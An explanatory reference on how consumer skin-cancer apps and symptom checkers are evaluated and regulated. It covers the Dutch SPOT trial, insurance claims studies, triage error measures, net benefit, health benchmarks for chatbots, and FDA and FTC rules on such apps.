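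This explanation is plausible but incomplete. People who were already worried about a spot were probably more likely to volunteer, and that alone could account for much of the gap between participants and everyone else. If the control group was unusually quick to see a doctor, the difference in benign lesions should have been smaller too, but it was clear.

SkinVision and DSW paid for the trial, though the researchers initiated and designed it. The main findings are unfavourable to SkinVision, so it is hard to argue that its money bought a good result. The sponsor's influence is more of a concern in how people describe the uncertain result. The researchers write of a "modest trend" towards finding more skin cancer, which is a generous description of a difference that chance could easily explain. But they also think that offering an app of this accuracy to a whole country is not the best strategy,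 and that offering it to people at higher risk might work better.

A year is also a short time. If the app did find more cancers, some may have been cancers that doctors would have found a few months later without it, and finding a slow-growing cancer slightly sooner may make little difference to the patient. Longer follow-up would normally help to settle this, but the control group also got the app after the first year, so the two groups will become harder to compare.

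### Why the earlier insurance study found larger effects

In an earlier study, Smak Gregoor and colleagues used claims from a different insurer, CZ, which offered SkinVision to its customers in 2019. They compared 18,960 users with 56,880 customers who hadn't used the app but were similar in age, sex, social and economic status, area, general health and history of skin cancer.

Over the year, 6.0% of users and 4.6% of non-users had a claim for skin cancer or a precancerous lesion, and 5.9% of users and 1.7% of non-users had one for benign growths and moles. Skin care cost an average of €65 for users and €43 for non-users. Including the cost of the app, the researchers calculated a cost of €2,567 for each additional cancer or precancerous lesion, and attributed €1,843 of that to benign lesions.

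The gap in benign claims was 4.2 percentage points, compared with 1.3 in the trial. One likely reason for the larger gap is that people chose whether to use the app. Someone who photographs a mole is probably already worried about it, and might have seen a doctor without the app. Matching people by age and medical history doesn't remove that difference. The researchers also checked claims for unrelated skin problems, such as varicose veins, and found them nearly equal in the two groups (5.3% and 4.9%). This makes it less likely that app users were more inclined to see dermatologists in general, but it doesn't rule out that they were worried about a particular mole.

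The other reason is that everyone in the claims study had used the app successfully at least once, whereas SPOT counted everyone who was offered it. In 2019, about 48,000 people installed the app and fewer than half got a successful result. If only half of those offered the app in SPOT used it, and it made no difference to the rest, the increase in benign claims among users would be about 2.6 points instead of 1.3. The real effect of using the app is therefore probably between the two studies' figures.

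Unlike the trial's published results, the claims study shows what happened to people after each kind of rating. The app rated only 24% of the photos as high, but 37% of users got at least one high rating because the average user checked more than three photos.

Of the people with at least one high rating, 9.1% had a claim for a cancer or precancerous lesion, and 9.9% had one for a benign lesion. At most 19% therefore had a dermatology claim for the kind of spot the app is meant to assess. Some of the others must have seen only a GP, since the data didn't include ordinary GP visits, and some will have heard from a teledermatologist that the spot was harmless. But some may have ignored the advice, which for someone with a melanoma is no better than the app missing it. The claims don't show how many people did this.

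### Do people stay at home after a low rating?

A wrong low rating does the most harm to someone who would otherwise have seen a doctor. The pilot at three Dutch general practices is informative because all 50 patients had contacted their GP about a spot before trying the app. Wakkee told the congress that half of them said they would stay at home after a low rating. The published figure appears to be narrower. Of the 28 patients who had a benign lesion and got a low rating, 15 (54%) said they would be reassured and cancel the appointment. With so few patients, the true share could plausibly be from about a third to nearly three-quarters.

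These 15 people were right to feel reassured, so the figure is weak evidence about false reassurance. The app gave only one patient a wrong low rating, for a precancerous lesion, and that patient would have gone to the doctor anyway. One person's response can't show how people with cancer would react. The question in the pilot, which SkinVision funded, was also hypothetical. The participants were about to see a doctor and could say they would cancel the appointment without having to do so.

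A larger sample would not remove that problem. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent Across Two Generations* draws on 116,890 sessions with Symptomate, a public symptom checker, but it too records what users said they intended to do. The pilot includes one example of real behaviour. A patient the researchers approached had already tried the app at home, got a low rating and no longer saw any reason to visit the GP. Wakkee's team is now following people to see what they actually do.

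Only 22 of the 50 patients in the pilot managed to use the app alone, and another 24 needed help from a researcher, relative or friend. In the other four cases even the researcher couldn't get a rating, because the spot was near an ear and under hair, or too pale for the app to distinguish from the surrounding skin. Someone alone at home might take a failed check as a reason to see the doctor, or might do nothing more about the spot.

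The insurance claims suggest that low ratings often don't stop people from seeing a doctor. Users who received only low ratings were still about twice as likely as similar non-users to have a claim for a benign lesion (3.5% against 1.7%). They may have been too worried for an app to reassure them. The finding fits the Dutch experiment with imaginary results, in which people were less inclined to follow advice that came with a low rating.

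Claims for skin cancer were about equally common among these users (2.8%) and similar non-users (2.6%). If low ratings had kept many people with cancer from seeing a doctor, there might have been fewer such claims among the users. But the users were probably more worried to begin with, which could have hidden a real effect. The claims also don't show whether a user had photographed the spot that the claim was for, so the 2.8% doesn't mean that the app missed all those cancers.

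The 885 users who had already had skin cancer or a precancerous lesion showed a different pattern. Their odds of a new skin-cancer claim were 17% lower than those of similar non-users. Their odds of a claim for unrelated skin problems were also lower, by 27%, so a simpler explanation than false reassurance is that people with this history who chose to use an app were less inclined to see dermatologists at all. False reassurance remains possible, and these are the people who most need regular checks.

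Suppose 1,000 people have booked a GP appointment about a spot, and 50 of them have cancer. An app with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity would give a low rating to 760 people with harmless spots and five with cancer. If half of each group cancelled, GPs would gain about 380 appointments, and two or three people with cancer would be diagnosed later. That is 152 unneeded visits avoided for each delayed diagnosis, which is worthwhile if a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as an unneeded visit. If the app caught only 70% of the cancers, the ratio would fall to about 51, barely above that threshold.

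If people with cancer are as likely to cancel their appointments as everyone else, more cancellations save more visits and delay more cancers, but the ratio between the two stays the same. People with cancer may be less likely to cancel if their spot is bleeding or growing. An app can strengthen that tendency by telling users with such symptoms to keep the appointment whatever the rating.

SPOT should eventually provide a more direct measure. The researchers plan to use the national pathology database to count melanomas the app missed in people who had used it within the previous two years. This will show how often a low rating was wrong. To find out whether low ratings also led people to put off seeing a doctor, they would need to know when each person first noticed a change and when they saw a doctor.

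## How is the quality of referrals measured?

Linking an app's records to a pathology database, as the SPOT researchers plan to do, takes years. In the meantime, most studies report how often a system names the right condition, which isn't the same as how often it gives the right advice. One chatbot in Lynch's test called a melanoma a basal cell carcinoma, but that mistake can still send the person to a doctor. A tool could also correctly recognise cellulitis, a skin infection that can spread quickly, but wrongly advise the person to wait until their next routine appointment to mention it. The developers of *symptomcheckR*, free software for scoring symptom checkers, measure only the advice because a health professional makes the final diagnosis anyway.

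### The direction and cost of errors

The simplest measures count errors in each direction:

under-triage rate = cases given less urgent advice than they need ÷ all cases

over-triage rate = cases given more urgent advice than they need ÷ all cases

Systems with similar overall accuracy can differ widely in their balance of over-triage and under-triage errors. In *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models assign one of four urgency levels to written cases. In the cases with one clear answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 79% of the time and GPT-5-mini 78%, but Gemini under-triaged 2.5% of the cases and GPT-5-mini 16.5%. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* found that symptom checkers had nearly the same accuracy in 2015 and 2020, while the number of over-triage errors for each under-triage error fell from 2.8 to 1.1.

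Both rates depend on the mix of cases, so researchers should also report them for each level of urgency. They should report coverage too, meaning the share of cases in which a tool gives a recommendation. In the sample data supplied with symptomcheckR, 22 symptom checkers gave no recommendation in about a fifth of 990 tests.

A plain count treats an emergency patient told to wait a day the same as one told to stay at home. An *urgency-weighted error* gives each mistake a cost:

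urgency-weighted error = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Here *w*ᵢ is the harm done by the advice in case *i*, and is zero if the advice was right. Suppose the harm is 100 for sending an emergency patient home, 20 for delaying one by a day, and 1 for an unneeded appointment. Five emergency patients sent home then count as much as 25 delayed by a day, or 500 unneeded appointments.

*IyàwóBench* (2026), a set of written cases about fever in Nigerian clinics, reports both accuracy and a safety score. The safety score covers only the worst mistake, which is keeping patients at the clinic for treatment when they need immediate referral. It is the share of 100 such patients for whom the model avoids this mistake. A model could get a perfect safety score even if it referred every patient with meningitis later the same day instead of immediately. Accuracy would count those delays as errors, but give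 them the same weight as any other error.

### Calibration where it matters

If a system produces probabilities, the ones near the referral threshold matter most, because small errors there change the advice. Researchers can check them by taking everyone whose predicted risk falls in a narrow range and calculating

calibration error near the threshold = share who had cancer − average predicted risk

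For a threshold of 2%, the range might be a predicted risk of 1% to 4%. Measuring the cancer rate in that range takes many users. If 20 of 1,000 users have cancer, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 3.1%. If two of 100 do, it could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, which is too wide to be much use for checking a 2% threshold.

Measures of ranking can't replace this check. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, point out that dividing every prediction by ten leaves the ranking unchanged, but a patient with a 40% risk would be told it is 4%.

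### Net benefit

*Net benefit* combines cancers found and unneeded visits in one figure:

net benefit = (cancers referred ÷ *N*) − (healthy people referred ÷ *N*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

where *N* is the number of users and *t* is the referral threshold. The last fraction works like an exchange rate. If a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as an unneeded visit, it equals 1/50, so 50 unneeded visits cancel out one cancer found.

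Suppose two systems assess the same 1,000 moles, of which 20 are cancers. System A refers far fewer people than System B, which is the app from the first example in this reference.

| | System A | System B | Refer everyone | Refer no one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers referred | 12 | 18 | 20 | 0 |
| Healthy people referred | 50 | 196 | 980 | 0 |
| Accuracy of the advice | 94.2% | 80.2% | 2.0% | 98.0% |
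| Net benefit per 1,000 people | 11.0 | 14.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

System A is more accurate, but System B has the higher net benefit. The difference in net benefit is equivalent to finding about three more cancers per 1,000 people with no extra visits. A system that never refers anyone would be more accurate than both.

Which system ranks higher depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unneeded visit. System A finds six fewer cancers than System B but avoids 146 unneeded visits, so it is the better choice if a missed cancer is less than about 24 times as bad as an unneeded visit. If a missed cancer is only 10 times as bad, System B would do worse than referring no one. If it is more than 392 times as bad, referring everyone would be best. Researchers can show these comparisons in a *decision curve*, which plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. Vickers and colleagues warn against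 using the curve to pick the threshold at which a model looks best. Researchers have to set the range first, based on a judgement about the harms of missed cancers and unneeded visits.

The example doesn't show whether System A is a worse model or just has too strict a cut-off. A fairer comparison holds the number of referrals constant:

sensitivity at referral rate *r* = cancers among the *r*% of users with the highest risk scores ÷ all cancers

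System B refers 214 of 1,000 users (21.4%). If System A's developer lowered its threshold until it also referred 214 people, and it then caught 19 cancers, A would be the better model. Comparing models at the same referral rate suits a service with a fixed number of appointments, but it is a poor way to choose a threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar objection to targets such as "at least 90% sensitivity", which can imply very different thresholds in different populations.

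They also show that accuracy can be misleading. They tested ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women and found 23% more cancers than it had predicted. Correcting the probabilities did not reduce the model's net benefit, but it made accuracy and the F1 score markedly worse. The F1 score, a common measure in image studies, ignores people whom a system correctly identifies as healthy.

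Net benefit in this form covers a single yes-or-no decision and assumes that people follow the advice. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* extends net benefit to more than two outcomes, which could suit a system that assigns several levels of urgency.

### How a study can flatter an app

None of these measures can correct for an unrepresentative set of cases. *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2020) reviewed nine studies of skin-cancer apps. The apps have changed since then, but later studies can repeat the mistakes of those nine.

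Participants chose which spots to test in only two of the nine studies. Researchers took the photos in seven studies, sometimes making up to ten attempts, and the other two used archive pictures, so none tested what happens when worried people photograph spots by themselves. Seven studies recruited only people who were being assessed by dermatologists or were due to have a lesion removed. Harmless lesions seen in a clinic may be harder to classify than those in the general public, so this selection doesn't always make an app look more accurate. But one study excluded lesions that were difficult to diagnose, and another dropped 31 of 195 lesions because the app rated different photos of them inconsistently, a problem that real users would face.

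Researchers also have to decide how to classify a "moderate risk" result. Counting it as a warning raised SkinVision's sensitivity by 17 to 57 percentage points and lowered its specificity by 11 to 45. The right choice depends on what the app told the user to do, which Freeman and colleagues found was often unclear.

Five studies accepted an expert's diagnosis of at least some lesions without a biopsy or follow-up. A later SkinVision study, also discussed in the review, shows how much this could matter. The app caught 271 of 285 cancers and precancerous lesions, a sensitivity of 95.1%. But 90 of the 285 were melanomas that had come to light after the app rated them moderate or high risk. People it had wrongly reassured had no equivalent way into the study. A dermatologist had judged each of the 6,000 "benign" lesions harmless from a single photo. If 30 of them (0.5%) were cancers that the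 app had also missed, its sensitivity would fall to 86%.

Results also go out of date when a developer updates the app, and the studies didn't specify which version of the algorithm they tested. Reviewers can also confuse apps because of their names. A *BMJ* correction explains that the review had confused an early version of SkinVision with an unrelated app called skinScan, for which it found no peer-reviewed study.

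Newer studies haven't produced a consistent figure. *Performance of Commercial Dermatoscopic Systems That Incorporate Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, Rosic and colleagues, 2024) found sensitivities for melanoma from 16% to 100% across commercial systems. The three studies of phone apps reported 80% to 93%.

### Counting the unreadable photos

Six of the nine studies in the *BMJ* review left out photos that the app couldn't assess. The most extreme was a SkinVision study of 199 spots chosen by visitors to a Dutch skin cancer day, in which 90 spots (45%) got no rating even with up to five attempts each. Dermatologists judged nine of the other 109 to be cancerous or precancerous, and the app rated six of those nine as high risk, a sensitivity of 67%.

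With the unreadable photos included, the formula becomes

sensitivity = (*F* + *a* × *U*) ÷ (*D* + *U*)

where *F* is the number of diseased spots the app flagged, *D* is the number among the readable photos, *U* is the number among the unreadable ones, and *a* is the share of unreadable cases that the app refers. Nobody published *U*. If disease was as common among the unreadable photos as among the others, it was about seven.

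| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unreadable photos left out, as published | 67% | 61% |
| Everyone with an unreadable photo referred | 81% | 33% |
| No one with an unreadable photo referred | 38% | 79% |

The published 67% applies to neither policy. The assumption about *U* may also be too optimistic, because Freeman and colleagues report that large or ulcerated tumours were hard to photograph. If disease was twice as common among the unreadable photos, sensitivity would be 88% with referral and 25% without it. How an app handles unreadable photos can therefore matter more than how accurately its model reads the rest.

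### Biopsy, expert panel or follow-up

Every measure so far needs a *reference standard*, the method that determines which cases had the disease. A biopsy is the usual choice for skin cancer, but pathologists don't always agree on the result. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals in which agreement between pathologists had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

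Doctors can't justify removing every harmless mole, so a study that relies on biopsies covers only lesions that someone found suspicious. *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* found that SkinVision had a sensitivity of 41.3% and a specificity of 82.9% when compared with the combined judgement of dermatologists and two AI imaging systems on 1,204 lesions. When compared with laboratory results for the 61 lesions that doctors removed, the figures were 83.3% and 60.0%. The first pair measures agreement with specialists' suspicions, and the second measures how well the app detects melanoma among lesions already under suspicion. The 83.3% appears to represent five of six melanomas, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 36%.

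Researchers can have an expert panel rate every photo and compare its ratings with the app's. Kränke, Efferl and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of a Smartphone-Based Neural Network Application for the Risk Assessment*, did this for SkinScreener, using photos that its users took in the summer of 2021. Three dermatologists rated 1,428 lesions as low, medium or high risk without seeing the app's answers. When medium and high risk both counted as a warning, the app had a sensitivity of 76.9% and a specificity of 80.9%, compared with 96.4% and 94.9% in an earlier clinic study.

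The results imply that the panel found about 307 lesions suspicious and that the app rated 71 of them low risk. About one in 14 of the app's 978 low-risk ratings therefore went to a lesion that dermatologists wanted examined. Nobody knows how many of those lesions were cancers, because the researchers had no biopsies or follow-up. The panel also saw only the photos. If a melanoma looked harmless in its photo, both the panel and the app could call it low risk, and the study would count that as a correct answer.

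This study is more realistic than those in the *BMJ* review because it used lay people's photos, but not all of them were kept. A researcher who worked for the app's maker at the time removed 139 of the 1,567 photos drawn at random, for reasons that included poor focus, skin folds, hair, dark skin, and bleeding or ulcers around the spot. Users may need advice most in these cases. Assuming the 139 contained the same share of suspicious lesions as the rest, sensitivity would be about 79% if the app referred all of them and 70% if it referred none.

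The senior dermatologist then re-examined the 71 apparent misses, this time knowing the app's rating, and agreed with the app on 22 of them. Reclassifying those 22 as harmless would raise the sensitivity to about 83%. Kränke and colleagues rightly kept the original figure as their main result. Rechecking only the cases where the panel and the app disagreed can correct errors that lowered the app's score but not errors that raised it. They nonetheless conclude that non-professionals can use such apps reliably, which is hard to justify when the app cleared 23% of the lesions the panel found suspicious.

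Following people up avoids some of these problems, because a missed cancer will often appear later in their medical records. Follow-up takes at least months, and some cancers stay hidden for longer. Freeman and colleagues recommend combining the two methods, using biopsies for lesions that doctors remove and follow-up for the rest.

### When the experts disagree

All three dermatologists in the SkinScreener study agreed on only 63% of lesions. Researchers often settle such cases by majority vote, which discards the minority's concern. Suppose three dermatologists would all refer 10 lesions, and only one would refer another 30. An app that refers only the first 10 has a sensitivity of 100% by majority vote. But the dermatologists cast 60 votes for referral and the app followed 30 of them, so its sensitivity is 50% by a *soft* measure, which counts votes.

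The soft measure is fairer if a lone vote for referral often signals real danger, but too harsh if such votes are mostly mistakes. Following up those 30 patients would show which is true. Missing a melanoma is much worse than an unneeded visit, so one dissenting vote for referral should at least prompt a second look. Kränke and colleagues gave a second look to the 32 lesions that two dermatologists rated low risk and the third rated high.

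Reporting results separately for easy and disputed cases also helps, because it shows whether disagreement explains a system's errors. Rikhye and colleagues compared the top three suggestions from Google's dermatology model with those from dermatologists, using patients' own photos. When the reviewing panel was unanimous, dermatologists included the right condition 95% of the time and the model 72%. When the panel disagreed completely, the figures were 73% and 62%. The gap was wider on the cases with the clearest answers, so ambiguity can't be the main reason the model did worse than dermatologists.

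### What the health benchmarks grade

Benchmarks for chatbots have begun to measure the quality of advice. OpenAI's HealthBench scores replies in 5,000 conversations against criteria written by physicians. Its themes include emergency referrals, asking for missing context and responding under uncertainty, so a chatbot can lose points for hedging needlessly as well as for sounding too sure. HealthBench Professional covers 525 tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot, which makes it less relevant to the public. *MDIA* (2026), which tests a diagnostic system on HealthBench Professional, cautions that such benchmarks can't replace clinical trials and that a company may have a conflict of interest when it supplies both the test and the models.

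A reply that gives bad advice about urgency can still score well overall by earning points for other things. *AcuityBench* tests urgency alone, using 369 of HealthBench's emergency-referral cases and 545 cases from other sources. Emergency physicians labelled most of them, with five rating each case. The models answered each case twice, once by choosing a level of urgency and once in an ordinary reply, from which another model inferred the level.

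Every model over-triaged less and under-triaged more in its ordinary replies than when choosing a triage level. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first when choosing a level, with 85% correct and 7% under-triaged, but sixth in conversation, with 72% correct and 26% under-triaged. In emergencies, a common fault was to suggest a call to the doctor first and mention the emergency department only later.

Some of this gap may come from the scoring, as in the retest of the ChatGPT Health cases. The judging model agreed with human raters on about 75% to 84% of a sample of replies, though two humans agreed with each other on only 73%. Half of the clear cases were emergencies, so the overall rates don't reflect performance on a typical day's questions. The models also date from May 2026 or earlier.

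The physicians disagreed too much on 217 cases to give a usable label. The models' repeated answers varied less on these cases than the physicians' opinions did. GPT-5.4 was good at explaining why the physicians disagreed, but an expert who reviewed 20 of the hardest cases accepted its choice of urgency in only 10, and the panel's middle answer in only six. A benchmark that forced a single answer on such cases would mostly measure agreement with whichever opinion it had adopted.

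*Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026) measured how well models recognised severe skin disease, whether or not they named it correctly. The models had limited success with images alone. Several detected more than half of the severe cases when they also had details from clinical notes, but a person at home doesn't have these notes to provide.

*Dental-TriageBench* (2026) tests whether models refer dental patients to the right kinds of care. Nearly 80% of its cases need referral for at least two kinds, and the models tended to list too few, whereas human dentists kept their referrals broad when unsure. It provides little evidence about whether a chatbot would tell someone with a toothache to stay at home.

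### From written cases to trials

Each kind of study answers a different question:

| Study | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written cases | Whether the system chooses the right urgency from a clear description | Whether it recognises danger in a photo |
| Photo benchmark | How well it separates diseases in those photos | How often its advice is right for the public |
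| Prospective study of intended users | Sensitivity, calibration and failed photos in ordinary use | Whether people are better off with the tool |
| Randomised trial | The effect on visits, costs and common diagnoses | The effect on rare outcomes, unless it is very large |

Testing a tool on written cases is cheap and can cover emergencies that would be dangerous to test on real people. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, criticise the usual cases because they come from textbooks and include facts that a patient wouldn't know. They recommend using at least 45 cases based on real patients' questions, having two panels of physicians set the answers, and having at least two people enter the symptoms. A tool that does well should then go through a study with users and, finally, a clinical trial.

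Any such test should also measure how well people choose the right level of care without the tool. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel reviewed 19 studies in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025). Symptom apps chose the right level of care in 11.5% to 90% of cases, language models in 58% to 76%, and lay people without a tool in 47% to 62%. The weaker apps would therefore make many people's decisions worse.

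Prospective studies use real patients instead of invented ones. *Performance of a new symptom checker in patient triage* tested a prototype on Canadians who had come to a hospital or a primary-care clinic. Its advice was right for 73% of them and potentially harmful in 2% to 3% of encounters. It wrongly sent 27% of the emergency-department patients to hospital, but only 7% of the primary-care patients, so the result depended heavily on where the researchers recruited. Because everyone had already decided to seek care, the study couldn't show how the tool would affect people who were still deciding.

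### A protocol for a consumer photo tool

The dermatologists and GPs in Sangers and colleagues' focus groups couldn't agree on a minimum accuracy for skin-cancer apps, but they wanted independent tests on people like the apps' users. For a mole checker, such a test could work as follows.

1. Before collecting data, the evaluators publish the intended users, the exact software version, the levels of urgency and a range of referral thresholds, such as 1% to 5%. They also decide how to treat moderate ratings and failed photos.
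2. They run written cases and stored photos to catch obvious faults cheaply. The set includes blurred pictures, missing uploads, rare cancers and dark skin. A tool that reassures people about a photo it never received goes no further.
3. They enrol 10,000 consecutive users, who choose their own spots and take photos at home on their own phones. Nobody removes difficult cases afterwards.
4. They record every attempt, including abandoned ones, along with the advice on the screen. Before showing it, the tool asks what the person had been planning to do.
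5. Dermatologists who don't know the tool's rating examine everyone it flagged, everyone whose photo failed, and a random tenth of the people it reassured. They biopsy suspicious spots. Medical records show which of the 10,000 develop skin cancer over the next year.
6. The report gives under-triage and over-triage for each level of urgency, sensitivity with failed photos included, calibration near the threshold, and net benefit compared with referring everyone, no one, and those who had planned to go anyway. It breaks the results down by age, skin tone and part of the body, with margins of error.
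7. If the results are good, a randomised trial compares the tool with a simple list of warning signs and counts visits, operations, costs and the stage of any cancers.

Estimating the app's sensitivity requires both the random tenth and the medical records. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, the app reassured 7,930, of whom 10 had cancer. Examining 793 of them would find about one of those cancers, too few for a reliable estimate. The records can reveal most of the others, and the examinations give a rough idea of how many the records miss. Even with both, if the app caught 90 of 100 cancers, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 95%.

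The developer should keep monitoring the system after release because phones, users and software change. It can track the share of people referred, the share of failed photos and the spread of risk scores each week, and rerun a fixed set of test cases before each update. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate, though steady figures don't prove that the advice is still safe.

Missed cancers take longer to appear but matter more. An independent group should review every melanoma diagnosed within a year of a low rating, and check whether the user photographed that spot and what the tool advised. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, missed cancers per 10,000 users would rise from about 10 to 20. At 90% sensitivity, the chance of 20 or more misses would be less than 1%, so a developer with complete records could detect the change. The developer should decide before release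 how many missed cancers will lead it to lower the referral threshold or withdraw the tool, because afterward it will have commercial reasons to wait for more data.

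## What do regulators require?

A regulator can force a developer to fix or withdraw an unsafe tool, but usually only if the tool counts as a medical device. In the United States and Europe, this depends mainly on what the maker intends the product to do. The US legal definition of a device includes products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. An app that uses a phone's camera to rate a mole's cancer risk generally meets that definition, though the camera itself doesn't. Small print saying "this is not a diagnosis" may not change that, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US device regulator, can also consider how a company designs and advertises its product.

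### The US exemption for decision support

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports medical decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, summarise:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or certain signals from tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
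3. It supports or advises a health professional.
4. It explains its recommendations well enough that the professional doesn't have to rely mainly on them.

A mole checker fails the first condition because it analyses a photo, and the third because it advises a patient. A chatbot that answers a written question about a mole meets the first but still fails the third. The fourth condition suggests that the audience matters because doctors can check the software's reasoning against their own knowledge, while most patients can't.

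The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption on 6 January 2026, without asking for public comment. Its 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a doctor one specific answer instead of a list of options. Under the new version, the FDA won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the exemption's other conditions.

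The FDA also gives some risk scores the same leeway, though it gives none to mole checkers. In one of its examples, software predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted the risk over the next 24 hours, it would need FDA review. The FDA wants more oversight for more urgent decisions, which is reasonable because a doctor has less time to notice a mistake.

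On the same day, the FDA loosened its policy on wellness products such as fitness watches. These products can now estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without review if the maker offers the figures only for wellness. A watch may tell its wearer that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but it may not call the reading abnormal or apply a clinical threshold. Gonzalez and Newberger expect that telling people to seek medical advice without saying why will confuse them. They are probably right, since the wearer would not know whether to go that day or mention it at the next check-up.

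A mole checker can't use the wellness policy either, because its purpose is to find disease. A questionnaire might not need FDA review, though, because the agency has long chosen not to enforce device rules on apps that turn a checklist of symptoms into a list of possible conditions and advice on when to see a doctor. A US company may face fewer obstacles if its app only asks whether a mole has grown or bled than if it also analyzes a photo.

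### The March 2026 order on skin-lesion software

The FDA's detailed rules for skin-cancer software cover only software that doctors use. The agency has approved two such devices for dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a lesion. MelaFind, approved in 2011, photographs the lesion in several wavelengths of light, and Nevisense, approved in 2017, measures the skin's electrical impedance. Both were in class III, the strictest US category, until the FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), an order that took effect in April, moved them to class II. Makers of similar devices can now avoid the full approval process if they show that their device is as safe and effective as one already on the market.

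They also have to meet a set of conditions:

- Doctors who use the device must classify lesions more accurately than doctors who don't.
- The device alone must catch at least 90% of lesions with a high potential to spread, or the maker must give a clinical reason for accepting less.
- The maker must justify the device's specificity, though the order sets no minimum.
- Tests must cover the ages, body sites and skin types of the intended patients, and the maker must analyse the results by group.
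- The label must give those results with margins of error, describe the patients whose data trained the algorithm, and name any groups for whom the device may not work as expected.
- The maker must collect further data after release, unless the FDA decides that the earlier data are enough.

One commenter wanted the FDA to require the whole margin of error to lie above the 90% minimum, but the rule doesn't include that requirement. A device that catches 90 of 100 melanomas can therefore pass, whereas under the stricter standard it would have to catch about 96.

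Requiring a minimum sensitivity also doesn't stop a device from flagging almost everything. DermaSensor, a handheld device that the FDA authorised in January 2024, caught 95.5% of cancers in its main study but had a specificity of only 20.7%, according to Innolitics' *DEN230008*. If it performed the same on the 10,000 people in the earlier example, 100 of whom have cancer, it would refer about 7,850 people who don't have cancer.

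DermaSensor isn't meant for the general public, though. In authorising it, the FDA created a separate class II category for devices used by doctors without training in skin cancer. The FDA's *Product Classification* describes these devices as giving a second reading after someone has identified a suspicious lesion. In that role, low specificity does less harm, because the doctor was already considering a referral. By the study's figures, a positive result would raise the odds of cancer by only about a fifth, while a negative result would divide them by nearly five.

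The March order is stricter about who may use the devices it covers. It limits them to doctors trained in diagnosing and managing skin cancer, such as dermatologists, and requires a prescription. It also excludes general screening and triage, which the FDA says would need more data. One of the agency's main reasons is that choosing which lesions to assess takes expertise, so the order requires the devices to be tested on lesions chosen by people like the intended users. A device that works on lesions a dermatologist finds suspicious could do much worse on those that worry the general public.

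Even with these limits, the order was controversial. Most members of an expert panel that advised the FDA in 2022 thought the agency didn't yet know enough to set such conditions, and some wanted to keep the devices in class III. The FDA replied that it had data from the two approved devices, published studies and its own safety databases. It also argued that the devices pose less risk because they only add to a doctor's assessment.

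That argument doesn't apply to an app that people use alone. The panel advised holding standalone devices to a higher standard of accuracy than devices that assist a doctor. If the FDA follows that advice, 90% sensitivity won't be enough for a consumer app, though the agency hasn't said what would be.

The order also affects how quickly a maker can respond to missed cancers. The FDA expects a new application when a maker changes the device's cut-offs or training data, unless the agency has approved a plan for the change in advance. This stops a company from quietly raising its cut-off to reduce complaints about false alarms. But it could delay a company that wants to lower the cut-off because its device is missing melanomas, so a maker would do well to get a plan approved before release.

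Data collected after release can take years to arrive. The FDA suggests that makers generally enrol the first participant within six months of agreeing a study plan, and the last within three years.

### Is any consumer skin-cancer app authorised in the US?

In an order published on 25 March 2026, the FDA said it had not authorised any phone or web app that gives lay people diagnostic information about their skin. It was replying to commenters who feared that the order would open the way to such apps or be read as a sign of approval. The agency agreed that the apps carry different risks and left them out of the order. Some commenters wanted the FDA to require consumer apps to use dermoscopic images instead of phone photos, but it declined to address this.

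On 16 March 2026, SkinVision (2026) announced a pivotal trial with Mayo Clinic, the large American hospital group, to provide the evidence the FDA requires. Mayo Clinic has a financial interest in the technology. The announcement doesn't give the number of participants, the accuracy SkinVision's app must reach or a completion date.

In the announcement, SkinVision describes the app's result as an "informational indication" that a spot may need a professional's attention. In Europe, its *Instructions for Use* states more directly that the app gives lay people an immediate indication of their risk of the most common skin cancers. The softer wording may reassure US regulators, but users will probably respond to a low rating in much the same way whatever the company calls it.

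Because the FDA has never authorised a comparable app, SkinVision will probably need the agency to create a new category of device. Later apps of the same kind would have to meet that category's conditions, so this trial could influence the evidence the FDA requires for every consumer skin-checking app.

### Misleading advertising

Another US agency, the Federal Trade Commission, acts against companies that make misleading claims, whether or not their product is a medical device. In 2015 it took action against the marketers of MelApp and Mole Detective. Users photographed a mole and answered questions about it, and the apps rated the melanoma risk as low, medium or high. The commission alleged that the marketers lacked adequate evidence for claiming that the apps could detect melanoma, even at an early stage.

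The settlements barred the companies from making such claims again without evidence from tests on people. MelApp's marketer paid $17,963, and the American marketers of Mole Detective paid $3,930. Such small sums are unlikely to deter a large company, though an app loses much of its appeal if it can't be advertised as a melanoma detector. Consumer-protection enforcement also comes late. The commission objected after people had already relied on the claims, whereas device rules require a company to produce its evidence before it sells the product.

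### Chatbots that disclaim diagnosis

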